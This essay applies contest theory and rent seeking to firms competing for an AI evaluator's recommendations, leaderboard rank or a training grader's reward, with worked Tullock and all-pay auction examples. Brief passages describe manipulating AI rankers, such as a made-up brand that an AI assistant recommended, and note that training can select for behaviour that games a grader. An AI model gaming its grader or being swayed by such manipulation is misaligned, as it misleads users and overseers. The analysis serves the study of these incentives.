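# Wasteful competition when many agents optimize against a common AI evaluator

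## Many contestants and one AI evaluator

AI systems now make choices that people and firms will pay to influence: which web page an answer cites, which product a shopper buys, which language model tops a ranking. When many contestants face the same system, each has a reason to spend money to influence its choice, and much of that money only offsets what rivals spend. Economists have studied this kind of competition since the 1960s, mostly in cases involving monopolists and import licences. Their models, called contest theory, predict how much contestants spend and how much of that spending is a loss to society.

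Suppose five sellers of electric kettles compete for an AI assistant's recommendation. A shopper asks for a kettle and the assistant recommends one. The seller of that kettle earns $100, and the other four earn nothing.

The assistant is the *evaluator*, the AI system that scores, ranks or selects among contestants. It is a common evaluator because it evaluates all five sellers. The $100 is the *prize*, written V, which is the money value to a contestant of coming first. The sellers are in a *contest*, a competition in which nobody recovers their effort whether or not they win, unlike an ordinary auction, where the losers keep their money. *Effort* means whatever a seller puts in to raise its chances, including cash, staff time and computing.

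A seller's effort can go into *improvement*, which raises the value delivered to users whether or not it raises the score, or *manipulation*, which raises the score without raising that value. A kettle that switches itself off reliably is better for the shopper even if the assistant never detects this. A seller who rewrites a product page around phrases that happen to sway the assistant is manipulating the score. Plenty of real work combines the two, such as writing a clearer list of dimensions, which helps both the assistant and the shopper. Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*, a short biography of the economist, describes a pure case of manipulation that long predates AI: exporters in Turkey shipped stones, dumped them overboard and collected export subsidies.

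### Why both sellers spend

Take just two of the sellers, A and B, and give each a single choice: spend $30 on tuning its page to the assistant, or spend nothing. If both do the same thing, the assistant is equally likely to name either. If only one spends, that one gets the recommendation. Their expected profits are:

| | B spends nothing | B spends $30 |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends nothing** | A $50, B $50 | A $0, B $70 |
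| **A spends $30** | A $70, B $0 | A $20, B $20 |

A earns more by spending, whatever B does. Spending earns A $70 instead of $50 if B doesn't spend, and $20 instead of $0 if B does. The same is true for B. So both spend, for a total of $60, and each still wins half the time, as it would have if neither had spent anything.

That bottom-right corner is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices where no contestant can gain by changing only its own choice. Both sellers would prefer the top-left corner, but neither can get there alone. If they agreed to stop spending, each would earn another $20 by breaking the agreement.

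Spending $30 for certain is a *pure strategy*. Some contests have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose the two sellers can spend any amount and the assistant always names the one that spent more. If A settles on $40, B will spend $41, so A does better with $42, and the amounts climb until they near $100, where the seller that is behind does better to spend nothing. Its rival then does better to cut back to a dollar, which gives the first seller a reason to spend again, so no pair of fixed amounts is stable. A pair of *mixed strategies*, in which each seller draws its spending at random from a range, can be stable. *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017), a survey of the field, defines the equilibrium in the same way as before, as one where no contestant can raise its expected payoff by switching to different odds. A rival that cannot tell what a firm will spend this quarter is in much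 the same position as if the firm chose its marketing budget at random, even though firms don't actually do so.

### Where the idea of rent seeking came from

Hillman and Long use *rent* to mean a privileged benefit that a competitive market would not provide. The kettle seller's $100 is a rent to the extent that it comes from being the one named rather than from making a better kettle. *Rent dissipation* is the using up of that benefit in the competition for it. The *dissipation rate* is the contestants' total spending divided by the value of the prize. It is 60% in the table above, and would be 50% if five sellers spent $10 each. At a Nash equilibrium the rate does not exceed 100% on average, because anyone who expected to lose money could stay out. Hillman and Long note that a model must include emotion or some other departure from rational behaviour to produce a higher average rate.

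They also observe that rent seeking is endemic wherever people cannot buy a benefit and depend on someone else's decision to get it. One of their examples is academic publishing, which has no unambiguous criteria for a good paper and where authors spend time on revisions meant to satisfy editors and reviewers. Sellers are in the same position when an AI assistant does not sell its recommendations, because they have to optimize for its evaluation instead.

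The theory began with a puzzle about monopoly. In the standard account, a monopolist's high price does harm by driving some buyers away, while the extra money the remaining buyers pay is just a transfer to the monopolist. When economists started to measure the harm in the 1950s, they found very little. Arnold Harberger estimated it at 0.07% of national product for the United States, and a later estimate was 0.01%. Gordon Tullock began *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008) by noting how odd it was that such studies kept finding tiny costs for practices that economists deplore.

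Tullock argued that people spend resources to win or prevent a transfer. *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) gives the simplest version. A firm spends $99 driving out its competitors to earn a monopoly profit of $100. Proper accounts show a profit of $1, so an economist reading them would conclude that the monopoly hardly mattered, even though securing it used $99 of resources. Theft works the same way. The stolen money only changes hands, but thieves spend time stealing and their victims pay for protection. The *American Economic Review* and the *Southern Economic Journal* rejected his original paper as wrong, and the *Journal of Political Economy* rejected it on the grounds that its ideas were already well known. It came out in a new and little-read journal, and Tullock recalled no response to it.

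Seven years later, Anne Krueger independently reached the same idea in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) and named it rent-seeking. She studied how firms competed for import licences, and found that they responded to the allocation rules much as contestants respond to a scoring rule. Where governments allocated licences in proportion to capacity, firms had reason to build plant they did not need, even though the total number of licences was fixed. Where every applicant received a share, too many small importers entered the trade. Where officials used their discretion, firms paid for trips to the capital, hired officials' relatives, or offered bribes. Krueger estimated that rents from all sources equalled 7.3% of national income in India in 1964, and that rents from import licences equalled about 15% of national product in Turkey in 1968.

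These figures measure the value of the prizes. Krueger did not observe what firms spent to win them, and argued only that it would be surprising if they failed to compete for sums that large. Richard Posner's *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974) assumes full dissipation, meaning that firms keep spending on a monopoly until the expected profit from getting one is zero, so total spending equals the value of the prize. He calculated that Harberger's numbers would then imply a loss from the contest about thirty times the loss economists had been measuring, though he did not trust the inputs. His method depends on full dissipation, which Tullock himself came to doubt because he saw far less rent seeking than the size of the available rents would suggest. Spending is also hard to measure directly, since a kettle seller would call it marketing and, as Hillman and Long point out,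 outsiders rarely see it and winners tend to credit their own competence.

### What a common evaluator changes

Now let twenty shoppers want kettles, with each recommendation worth $100. Suppose that $300 of testing will uncover a quirk in an assistant, and that a seller who alone exploits the quirk raises its chance of winning from one in five to seven in ten. If the shoppers use twenty unrelated assistants, a quirk in any one of them is worth an extra $50, and nobody pays $300 to find it. If all twenty use the same assistant, the quirk is worth $1,000. In general the search pays when

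m × Δ × V > F

where m is the number of recommendations the evaluator hands out, Δ is the rise in the chance of winning each, V is the prize and F is the fixed cost of finding the weakness. Dividing the shoppers among separate evaluators shrinks m and leaves F where it was.

The prizes add up to $2,000 in both cases, but a shared evaluator gives sellers a new reason to spend because they can pay once for work that influences every recommendation. If each dollar could influence only one recommendation, sharing an evaluator would not give them that reason.

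Then the rivals copy. A trick that works on a public product page is there for anyone to read, and imitation is cheaper than discovery; say it costs $100. For a seller whose four rivals all use the trick, copying pays as long as it wins back more than five percentage points of the $2,000. Once all five have it, each is back to one chance in five. Together they have spent $700, and the shoppers are looking at the same kettles. (Quick copying also weakens the motive to search in the first place, since few sellers would pay $300 for a day's lead. A specialist who does the testing once and sells the result to all five gets round that problem.)

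Computer criminals have long favored widely used systems because the same tools work on more machines. *CyberInsecurity (2003)*, a report on Microsoft's dominance, warned that nearly all users' computers relied on one operating system, with the same vulnerabilities worldwide. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* explained that attackers want to infect as many machines as they can without paying for new tools, and at the time they could buy ready-made Windows malware on a black market that hardly existed for Macs. A 2008 game-theory paper by the security researcher Adam O'Donnell, reported in Computerwoche, estimated that if antivirus software on PCs catches about 80% of attacks, Macs become an attractive target at around 16% of the market. At that share, there are about as many Macs as there are PCs on which the antivirus software would miss the attack.

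The comparison has limits. Malware writers are not competing for a single recommendation, and the operator of a common evaluator also benefits from scale, since one repair protects every user. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper on what happens when a single algorithm makes all the decisions in a domain, warns against condemning the practice through a quick analogy with crops that one pest can wipe out. The same caution applies to the analogy with operating systems. The inequality carries over, but whether it holds in a given market depends on F, which a good operator can raise.

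Research on such "monocultures" has mostly been about shared mistakes rather than wasteful competition. According to the summary in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that welfare can fall when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it beats every alternative available to each of them, because its errors then coincide. A mistake that would have lost a kettle seller one sale then loses it twenty. Contest theory adds that the seller responds by spending money to avoid being hurt by the mistake, or to make it hurt its rivals.

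### Search, marketplaces, and training and leaderboards

Publishers and brands compete to be cited or mentioned in AI search answers. They use *generative engine optimization* (GEO), which means changing content so that AI answer engines retrieve, cite or recommend it. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) described a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. Because there was no product to improve, all of the effort was manipulation. The episode is good evidence that an evaluator can fail in this way, but it doesn't show how much real deodorant makers spend on GEO. Such manipulation harms readers who get a worse answer and honest firms that lose sales or pay to defend them.

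The stakes are higher in a marketplace with AI buyers, because the evaluator's choice is itself the purchase. Sellers initially bear the cost of competing for the order, and buyers share it if prices rise or the agent picks badly. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* models a freight market in which language-model agents choose on behalf of the firms shipping goods, and prices, capacities and ratings adjust to their choices. These choices are extremely concentrated on the first day, but whether they stay that way depends on the market's institutions, not on the language models. This suggests that a common evaluator need not keep picking the same winner.

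On leaderboards, which rank AI models, the contestants are the developers. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) defines the prize as what having the top-ranked model is worth to a developer. It allows for many leaderboards at once, since one customer may want the best open-weight model and another the best small one. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) describes developers who divide their investment among skills such as mathematics and coding to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. A developer's payoff is its win rate minus its costs. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so no developer rationally spends more than the equivalent of 1.

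In their data, developers improved most in the categories where they lagged but kept their particular strengths, and usage spread across more developers as the top of the ranking grew crowded. These results suggest fairly benign competition under one evaluator, but the accompanying model assumes that investment always produces real capability, so it leaves out manipulation. When developers do tune a model to the test, some of the harm falls on users, who choose a model that is worse than its rank suggests.

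Training is a less obvious contest, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and the training process reinforces whatever scored well. The contestants are candidate behaviours, the prize is reinforcement, and the developer pays for the computing. Selection on the score can produce manipulation even if no firm decides to manipulate anything. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) describes a parallel from science, a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which careless research methods take over although no scientist adopts them in response to incentives. Scientists who use careless methods publish more, so they are more likely to get positions and train the next generation.

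### Goodhart's law and the amount of spending

All three arenas illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. Braganza ties the law to competition. Ranking people or products requires a single scale, which captures the real goal imperfectly because whoever builds it has limited time and information. Competitors then make the scale their target.

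The law predicts that the five kettle sellers will work on the assistant's score, but not whether they will spend $5 or $95 between them. Contest theory can predict the amount if we know the prize, the number of contestants, what effort costs them, and the rule that converts their efforts into chances of winning. The amount depends heavily on that rule. If the assistant's choice is noisy, as in the formula Tullock proposed in 1980, five equal sellers may spend less than the full $100. If the highest effort always wins, the contest is an all-pay auction, and Hillman and Long report that equal sellers spend the whole $100 on average, however many there are.

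Spending can also be wasteful when the measure stays good. If each of the five sellers puts $15 into manipulation and all their scores rise by the same amount, the assistant still names the same kettle, and the combined $75 is wasted. Conversely, the measure can fail with almost no spending, because a trick that costs one seller a dollar, and that no rival has noticed, can put the worst kettle first.

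## Noisy rankers and the Tullock contest

If an AI assistant is asked for a kettle twenty times, in slightly different words, it may not name the same seller every time. A seller who works harder on its page than its rivals is then more likely to win, but not certain to. Tullock's formula for contests like this comes from *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980). His contestants bid for a political favour, and the highest bidder could still lose. Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (1994) explain in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* that the politician may have other considerations, or may be unable to tell the bids apart exactly.

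### The success function and the payoff

Let xᵢ be the effort of seller i, in dollars. In a Tullock contest among n sellers, the chance that seller i wins is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

and if nobody spends anything, each seller has a chance of 1/n. A rule like this, which turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning, is a *contest success function*. The exponent r is the *sensitivity*. At r = 1 the contest is a raffle, in which a seller who buys 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30% chance. At r = 0 effort makes no difference, and as r grows without limit the contest turns into an all-pay auction.

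Seller i expects to earn

πᵢ = V × pᵢ − xᵢ

because it pays xᵢ whether or not it wins. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, a survey, points out that pᵢ can also stand for a share of the prize. The same formula therefore covers an assistant that spreads a month of kettle recommendations over several sellers, as long as each seller cares only about its expected income. The formula makes no distinction between manipulation and improvement, so it gives the amount of spending and leaves open how much of it is waste.

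### What each seller spends

A seller keeps adding effort until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected prize. Write S for the sum of the rivals' xʳ terms, which the seller takes as given. Its chance is then xᵢʳ / (xᵢʳ + S), and differentiating gives the condition

V × r xᵢʳ⁻¹ S / (xᵢʳ + S)² = 1

with the gain from one more dollar on the left and its cost on the right. The sellers are identical, so suppose they all spend the same amount x. Then S is (n−1)xʳ, the denominator is n²x²ʳ, and all the powers of x cancel except one:

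r(n−1)V / (n²x) = 1, so x = r(n−1)V / n²

Multiplying by n gives total spending of r(n−1)V/n. The dissipation rate is therefore r(n−1)/n. For a prize of $100:

| Sellers (n) | Sensitivity (r) | Each spends | Total | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 5 | 1 | $16 | $80 | $4 |
| 10 | 1 | $9 | $90 | $1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | $8 | $40 | $12 |
| 5 | 1.25 | $20 | $100 | $0 |

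As the number of rivals grows, each seller spends less, but total spending rises. In a raffle, every new ticket lowers the value of all existing tickets. A seller who holds half the tickets bears much of that loss itself, so it has more reason to hold back than a seller who holds a tenth, whose new tickets mostly reduce the value of other sellers' tickets.

### Where the formula fails

The last row of the table shows the highest sensitivity at which the formula works for five sellers. Each wins $20 on average and spends $20. At r = 1.5 the formula has each seller spending $24, for a total of $120, and expecting to lose $4. A seller can avoid that loss by spending nothing, so these spending levels are not an equilibrium. In general the expected profit is (V/n) × (1 − r(n−1)/n), which is negative once r exceeds n/(n−1). This limit is 2 for two sellers, 1.25 for five and about 1.11 for ten,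 and it approaches 1 as the number of sellers grows.

The calculus misses this because it compares each amount only with nearby amounts. When r is above 1, the first few dollars buy almost no chance of winning, so profit falls at first, then rises to a peak, then falls again. Setting the derivative to zero finds the peak but doesn't show whether profit there is above the zero a seller gets by staying out.

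Tullock's 1980 paper discusses at length the cases above the limit, in which two contestants together seemed to spend more than the prize was worth. Baye and colleagues call this a "false appearance" of over-dissipation. With two sellers and r = 3, the formula predicts that each spends $75 for an even chance at $100. But no pair of fixed amounts is stable, just as when the bigger spender always wins. There is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, though, and Baye and colleagues prove that average total spending in it never exceeds the prize. When contestants can choose any amount, including fractions of a cent, average total spending in the symmetric equilibrium equals the prize.

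In 1989, Millner and Pratt ran the game with pairs competing for $8 at r = 3. They used the formula to predict spending of 150% of the prize, but the participants spent 84%. That result made little sense until the correct equilibrium was known.

With more than two sellers, there is often a simpler solution in which some of them leave. Suppose there are five sellers and r = 1.5 again. If only three compete, each spends $33.33, for a total of $100, and they break even. The other two would lose money by joining. In general, when the sensitivity r is above 1, at most r/(r−1) sellers can compete on equal terms.

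Rational contestants can spend more money than they win if they divide the prize and value its first dollars more than later ones, as Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020) show in *Rent dissipation in share contests*. With five sellers and r = 1, total spending exceeds the prize if another dollar of revenue is worth more than $1.25 to each seller when their shares are equal. A young firm that needs a few sales to survive might value revenue this highly. It would still consider itself better off for competing. The effect disappears when the prize is large.

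### Entry

Suppose the number of sellers is no longer fixed, and anyone can join by paying an entry cost K, such as the cost of setting up a product listing that the assistant can read. At r = 1 the profit before that cost is V/n², so sellers keep entering until V/n² falls to about K. If K is $4, five sellers enter, spend $80 on the contest and pay $20 in entry costs. If K is $1, ten enter, spend $90 and pay $10. In both cases they spend the whole $100. Corchón treats K as what the contestant could have earned by doing something productive instead, so a slump in ordinary business draws more people into the contest.

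Entry matters most when the ranker is insensitive. At r = 0.5, sellers never spend more than $50 in total on the contest itself, however many take part. This leaves at least half the prize as profit, which attracts entrants. If the entry cost K is one cent, 5,000 sellers enter. Together they pay $50 in entry costs and spend almost $50 more competing.

Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, prove the general result: as entry costs fall towards zero, contestants use up nearly the whole prize once their entry costs are included. Their calculation for a small contest is more practical. Someone who observes four contestants at r = 0.5 would put the dissipation rate at 37.5%. If an entry cost is what kept a fifth contestant out, the true figure is between 85.5% and 100%. Anyone who estimates the cost of competing for AI recommendations by adding up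 optimization budgets could make the same error. (Some entry costs buy something useful, of course. A listing that the assistant can read may also help shoppers.)

An insensitive ranker also gives a seller a reason to submit extra entries, called *clones*. At r = 0.5, a seller who splits the same effort equally among four pages doubles its total weight in the formula, since 4 × √(1/4) = 2. At r = 1, splitting the effort leaves the total weight unchanged, and above r = 1 it reduces it.

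### What sensitivity means for an AI ranker

For any two sellers the formula reduces to

p₁/p₂ = (x₁/x₂)ʳ

so r is roughly the percentage by which the odds improve when a seller raises its effort by 1%. Against four equal rivals, a seller who puts in 10% more than they do raises its chance from 20% to 20.8% at r = 0.5, to 21.6% at r = 1 and to 25% at r = 3.

*Contest Functions*, a review by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya of where such formulas come from, describes r as a measure of noise, with a lower r meaning that the outcome depends more on luck. In an AI ranker, r combines how far effort moves the score with how reliably a small gain in score changes the outcome. To separate the two, suppose the ranker gives page i a score sᵢ and chooses by the *softmax rule*, under which the chance of winning is proportional to exp(βsᵢ). The *sharpness* β determines how much a lead in score counts. Suppose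 also that each doubling of effort xᵢ adds the same number of points, so that sᵢ = a ln xᵢ for some constant a. The chance of winning is then proportional to xᵢ raised to the power aβ, which is a Tullock contest with r = aβ. If doubling the effort adds one point, and a one-point lead gives odds of two to one, r is 1.

So a developer can raise r without changing the sharpness, by releasing a ranker whose scores are easier to shift. Even a fairly random ranker can have a high r if a little rewriting changes its scores a lot.

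Leaderboards that rank models by head-to-head votes fit this description well. In Raman and colleagues' model of these leaderboards, the chance of winning a comparison depends on the difference between two models' capabilities. In one of their examples, capability grows with investment x as a ln(1+x). If the win rate follows the usual logistic curve, one developer's odds against another are (1+x₁)ᵃ to (1+x₂)ᵃ, which is a Tullock contest in which everyone starts with one free unit of effort. Their general condition for a pure equilibrium is that returns to investment diminish fast enough relative to the curvature of the win-rate function. In this example, the condition is that a is below 1.

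The Tullock formula can also arise without any randomness in the ranker. Jia and colleagues describe a result of Baye and Hoppe about research contests in which each firm runs a number of trials and the best idea from any firm wins. Suppose sellers have a language model write many drafts of a product page, test them all, and publish the best. If the drafts are independent and equally promising, each is as likely as any other to be the best in the market. A seller who wrote 30 of the 100 drafts then wins 30% of the time, so r = 1 even if the top score always wins. An agent that learns from each test would win more often than its share of the drafts, since its later drafts improve on the earlier ones. *RLRF* (2025) describes agents that learn this way from a ranker's feedback to write higher-ranking documents.

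### The softmax rule

The logarithm in the last section did a lot of work. If effort adds to the score directly, without diminishing returns, the chance of winning is

pᵢ = exp(βxᵢ) / (exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₙ))

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed the softmax rule as an alternative to Tullock's formula. It makes the odds depend on the difference between two efforts rather than their ratio. He had warfare in mind, where a side that surrenders does not always lose everything. A contestant who makes no effort still has some chance under the softmax rule, but has none under Tullock's if any rival makes an effort. Similarly, an AI assistant might occasionally name a seller who has done nothing to optimize for it.

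Let x now count units of work rather than dollars, and let the cost of x units be cx²/2. Each unit then costs more than the one before, as it would if sellers made the easy changes first. One more unit of work raises the chance of winning by βpᵢ(1−pᵢ). With n identical sellers p is 1/n, so the gain is worth βV(n−1)/n², and it must equal the cost of the last unit, which is cx:

x = βV(n−1) / (n²c)

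Substituting this into the cost function and summing over the n sellers gives total spending of β²V²(n−1)² / (2n³c). With five sellers, a $100 prize, c = 1 and β = 0.2, each seller does 3.2 units of work at a cost of $5.12, and total spending is $25.60.

This formula too has a limit. It finds each seller's best choice only if the payoff curve bends downwards, and a sharp ranker makes the curve bend upwards for a seller who is behind, because catching up pays better and better as the gap closes. The second derivative of the chance of winning is β²p(1−p)(1−2p), which is never more than β²/(6√3). The formula is therefore safe whenever

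β²V/c ≤ 6√3 ≈ 10.4

For a $100 prize and c = 1, that means a β of up to about 0.32. With five sellers, the symmetric equilibrium breaks down almost as soon as β passes this value, when the sellers together are spending two thirds of the prize. At β = 0.4 the formula gives a total of $102.40, the same false over-dissipation that troubled Tullock.

The assumption of rising costs also matters, because the results are quite different when every unit of effort costs the same, as Hirshleifer assumed. In his example, two contestants compete for a prize of 100 with β = 0.04 and a cost of 1 per unit. When neither has made any effort, one unit adds one percentage point to the chance of winning, which is worth exactly what it costs, so neither side makes any effort. This outcome is impossible under Tullock's rule, because either side could then win the whole prize by spending a cent. If one side in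 Hirshleifer's example instead values the prize at 400, it spends about 66, while the other spends nothing and keeps a 6.7% chance of winning.

Ewerhart and Sun (2024), in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, find that with more contestants and constant unit costs, at most one contestant spends anything unless noise is low, and that some contestants randomize their spending when it is low. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) shows that when noise is very low, each contestant either always spends nothing or sometimes spends nearly as much as the second-highest value any contestant places on the prize. A market under such a ranker would have a few heavy spenders and many sellers who spend nothing, even if the sellers were initially identical.

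### Does cheaper manipulation raise waste?

Publishers who once stuffed pages with keywords can now have a language model cheaply rewrite a page to suit the ranker. If a rewrite costs a tenth of what it did, they might save nine tenths of the money or order ten times as many rewrites. We assume below that all of the effort is manipulation.

When the price of a rewrite falls to a tenth, sellers in a Tullock contest order ten times as many. If each unit of effort costs c, seller i's payoff is Vpᵢ − cxᵢ, and the same derivation gives x = r(n−1)V/(n²c). Each seller therefore spends cx = r(n−1)V/n², which does not depend on c. With five sellers and r = 1, each spends $16 whether a rewrite costs $16 or $1.60. Spending stays the same because multiplying everyone's effort by ten doesn't change anyone's chance of winning, so the sellers face the same contest in dollars as before.

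The result does not depend on constant unit costs. Dickson and colleagues derive a dissipation rate that includes the elasticity of cost, the percentage by which cost rises when effort rises by 1%. With the quadratic cost of the softmax example, the elasticity is 2 and spending halves, but it still does not depend on c. So spending stays the same while the volume of manipulation rises tenfold. If manipulated pages make the assistant's answers worse, users are worse off even though sellers spend the same amount.

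Under the softmax rule, by contrast, total spending has c in the denominator, so halving c doubles it. In the example, spending rises from $25.60 to $51.20 as each seller goes from 3.2 units of work to 6.4. A one-unit lead is worth as much as before but costs less to gain, so every seller works more and none gets ahead. Spending cannot keep doubling, because halving c again takes the contest past the limit on β²V/c. A fourfold fall in c has the same effect on spending as a doubling of β, so cheap writing tools can push sellers into the range where they randomize or drop out, even if the operator never changes the ranker.

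The choice of rule also matters when many shoppers share one assistant. If the same work counts towards twenty recommendations, the prize is in effect $2,000. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, five sellers spend 80% of that, or $1,600, the same as they would spend in twenty separate contests for $100. Under the softmax rule with β = 0.04 and c = 1, they would spend $20.48 over twenty separate contests and $409.60 on the shared one. Under either rule, the fixed cost of finding a weakness still favours attacks on a shared evaluator, but sharing also raises day-to-day spending only under something like the softmax rule.

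The results above assume that costs fall equally for everyone. Suppose two sellers compete at r = 1 and only one gets tools that cut the cost of its effort by three quarters. By Cornes and Hartley's formula for unequal contestants, total spending falls from $50 to $32. Each seller spends $16, and the one with the tools wins 80% of the time, so neither has much reason to spend more. When the other seller buys the same tools, total spending returns to $50. New technology may lower spending while only a few firms have it, then raise it again as it spreads.

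Cheaper tools can also bring in sellers who had stayed out. If four sellers with a unit cost of $1 compete for $100 at r = 1, they buy 75 units of effort in total, and an outsider's first unit is worth $100/75, or $1.33. An outsider with a higher unit cost than that stays out. If AI lowers the outsider's cost to $1, it enters, and total spending rises from $75 to $80. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, apply this reasoning to platforms that pay creators in proportion to the quality of their work, which is a Tullock contest with r = 1. They find that whether a creator enters depends on the cost of producing low-quality content. A tool that makes mediocre work cheap therefore brings in new creators even if good work costs no less than before.

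### Telling the two rules apart

It would therefore help to know which rule a real ranker follows, but records of past contests have not helped much with such questions. Jia and colleagues recount that Burke and Zinnes compared the softmax rule with a similar rule based on the normal distribution and found that the normal version predicted three data sets better. Hohle then reported that softmax fitted all six of his data sets better. Tullock's rule is even harder to distinguish from softmax, since it is softmax applied to the logarithm of effort. Researchers seldom observe effort, and results also affect it. When Jia studied professional basketball, he discarded games from the last weeks of the season because a team that is sure of its place may stop trying.

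AI rankers are easier to study, because an experimenter can choose the efforts and repeat the same question thousands of times. If one page has had one rewrite and another has had two, and the assistant picks the second page two times out of three, the result fits both Tullock's rule and the softmax rule. With ten times as many rewrites, 10 and 20, the second page's chance is still two in three under Tullock's rule but 99.9% under softmax. With nine more rewrites each, 10 and 11, its chance is 52% under Tullock's rule and still 67% under softmax. Counting rewrites is a crude measure of effort, so the experimenter would have to check that the tenth rewrite adds about as much effort as the first. A page with no rewrites is a weaker test, since an ordinary page may already contain some material that raises its ranking, which acts like the free unit of effort in the leaderboard example.

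Both rules could be wrong, because they assume that the odds between two contestants do not change when a third one leaves. Corchón doubts this and gives the example of a sports league in which removing one team can turn an even race between two others into a certain win, because the two no longer collect points against it. A language model that reads all the candidate pages side by side might well violate the assumption too, for instance when two of the pages are nearly identical. An experimenter can test for this by removing pages one at a time.

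Sellers' spending also helps show which rule fits a ranker. As the prize grows, the dissipation rate stays the same under Tullock's rule but rises in proportion to the prize under softmax with rising costs. The number of sellers matters differently too. Under Tullock's rule with r = 1, total spending on a $100 prize rises from $67 with three sellers to $80 with five and $90 with ten. In the softmax example, it falls from $29.63 to $25.60 to $16.20, because with many sellers each has so little chance of winning that another unit of work brings little return. If optimization budgets jumped after writing tools became cheaper, while the number of sellers and the value of a recommendation stayed the same, that would be evidence against Tullock's rule.

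*CHASE* (2026) comes close to the experiment needed to estimate r or β. It simulates creators who rewrite their documents over 20 rounds to rank higher under a fixed language-model ranker, with control runs that separate the effect of chasing rank from the effect of rewriting itself. Ranking incentives changed both the documents and the relationship between rank and quality. Estimating r or β would also require assigning the creators different amounts of rewriting, instead of letting them choose, and recording how often each one wins.

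## Winner-take-all rankers and the all-pay auction

A leaderboard lists the highest score first, however small the lead. Similarly, an assistant that always recommends the top-scoring kettle will pick the same seller whether it leads by a little or a lot. If a seller's score also rises reliably with its effort, the contest is an all-pay auction.

### Why no fixed budget is stable

*Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) gives a short proof that fixed budgets are unstable for any number of contestants.

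Suppose five sellers have each settled on an amount to spend. A seller that spends less than the highest amount is certain to lose, so it would do better to spend nothing. This means all the sellers that spend anything must spend the same amount. If only one seller spends, it could win with less. If several do, any one of them could add a cent and win the whole prize instead of a share. If nobody spends, any seller could win by spending a cent. In every case some seller has a reason to change, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies.

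### The equilibrium with equal sellers

There is an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Let F(x) be the probability that a seller spends x or less. A seller that spends x beats any one rival with probability F(x) and beats all n−1 of them with probability F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, so it expects to earn

V × F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ − x

A seller will only randomize over amounts that pay equally well. If $30 paid better than $40, it would never spend $40. Hillman and Samet show that when all sellers use the same strategy, the range starts at zero. Spending nothing earns nothing, so every other amount in the range must also earn nothing on average. Setting the expression to zero gives

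F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and V

An equivalent way to draw from this distribution is to pick a number u at random between 0 and 1 and spend V × uⁿ⁻¹. The average of uⁿ⁻¹ is 1/n, so each seller spends V/n on average and all n together spend V. For a prize of $100:

| Sellers (n) | Mean spending | Median spending | Winner's mean spending | Chance that the total exceeds $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
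| 2 | $50 | $50 | $66.67 | 50% |
| 3 | $33.33 | $25 | $60 | 48% |
| 5 | $20 | $6.25 | $55.56 | 46% |
| 10 | $10 | $0.20 | $52.63 | 45% |

With five sellers, most spend little and a few spend heavily. A seller spends less than a dollar almost a third of the time, and more than $50 about one time in six. Budgets above $50 make up 58% of all spending. Multiplying the median seller's budget by five therefore gives only $31, while total spending averages $100. The winner makes $44.44 on average, which equals the four losers' average combined loss.

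Unlike in the Tullock contest, the number of sellers does not affect total spending. This mattered for the older argument about monopoly. Economists such as Posner had justified full dissipation by assuming open competition for the prize, and critics replied that connections and inside knowledge keep most contests small. Hillman and Samet's result overcomes this objection, because two insiders are enough to use up the whole prize. Cheaper manipulation does not change total spending either, as in the Tullock contest.

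Not every seller has to take part. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) shows that with three or more equal contestants there are infinitely many equilibria. In one of them, two of three sellers always compete, while the third stays out half the time and otherwise spends at least $25. Expected total spending is $100 in all of these equilibria, so several idle sellers don't mean that the contest is cheap.

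Total spending falls if sellers dislike risk or must spend a minimum amount to compete. Suppose the smallest useful job on a product page costs $10. In Hillman and Samet's version, nobody receives the prize if nobody enters, so five sellers each stay out 56% of the time and together spend $94.38 on average. But an assistant would still have to recommend a kettle if no seller had spent anything. If it picks one at random in that case, staying out becomes slightly profitable, and average total spending falls to $87.50.

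### When a contest costs more than its prize

Total spending often exceeds the prize, although its expected value never does. If two sellers competing for a $100 prize draw $70 and $60, they spend $130 between them. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1999) calculate in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that the probability of total spending exceeding the prize is 0.50 with two contestants and falls to about 0.44 as the number of contestants grows.

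With two sellers, the total is as likely to be above its $100 average as below it. With more sellers, the total is below $100 more often than not, because the average is pulled up by a few contests in which two or three sellers all draw large amounts. As the number of sellers grows, the probability that the total stays within the $100 prize approaches e^(−γ), or about 0.56, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

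So if firms in a market together spent more than the prize was worth, that is not evidence that any of them was irrational or that the average dissipation rate is above 100%. Estimating that rate requires data from many contests, including those with low spending that go unreported.

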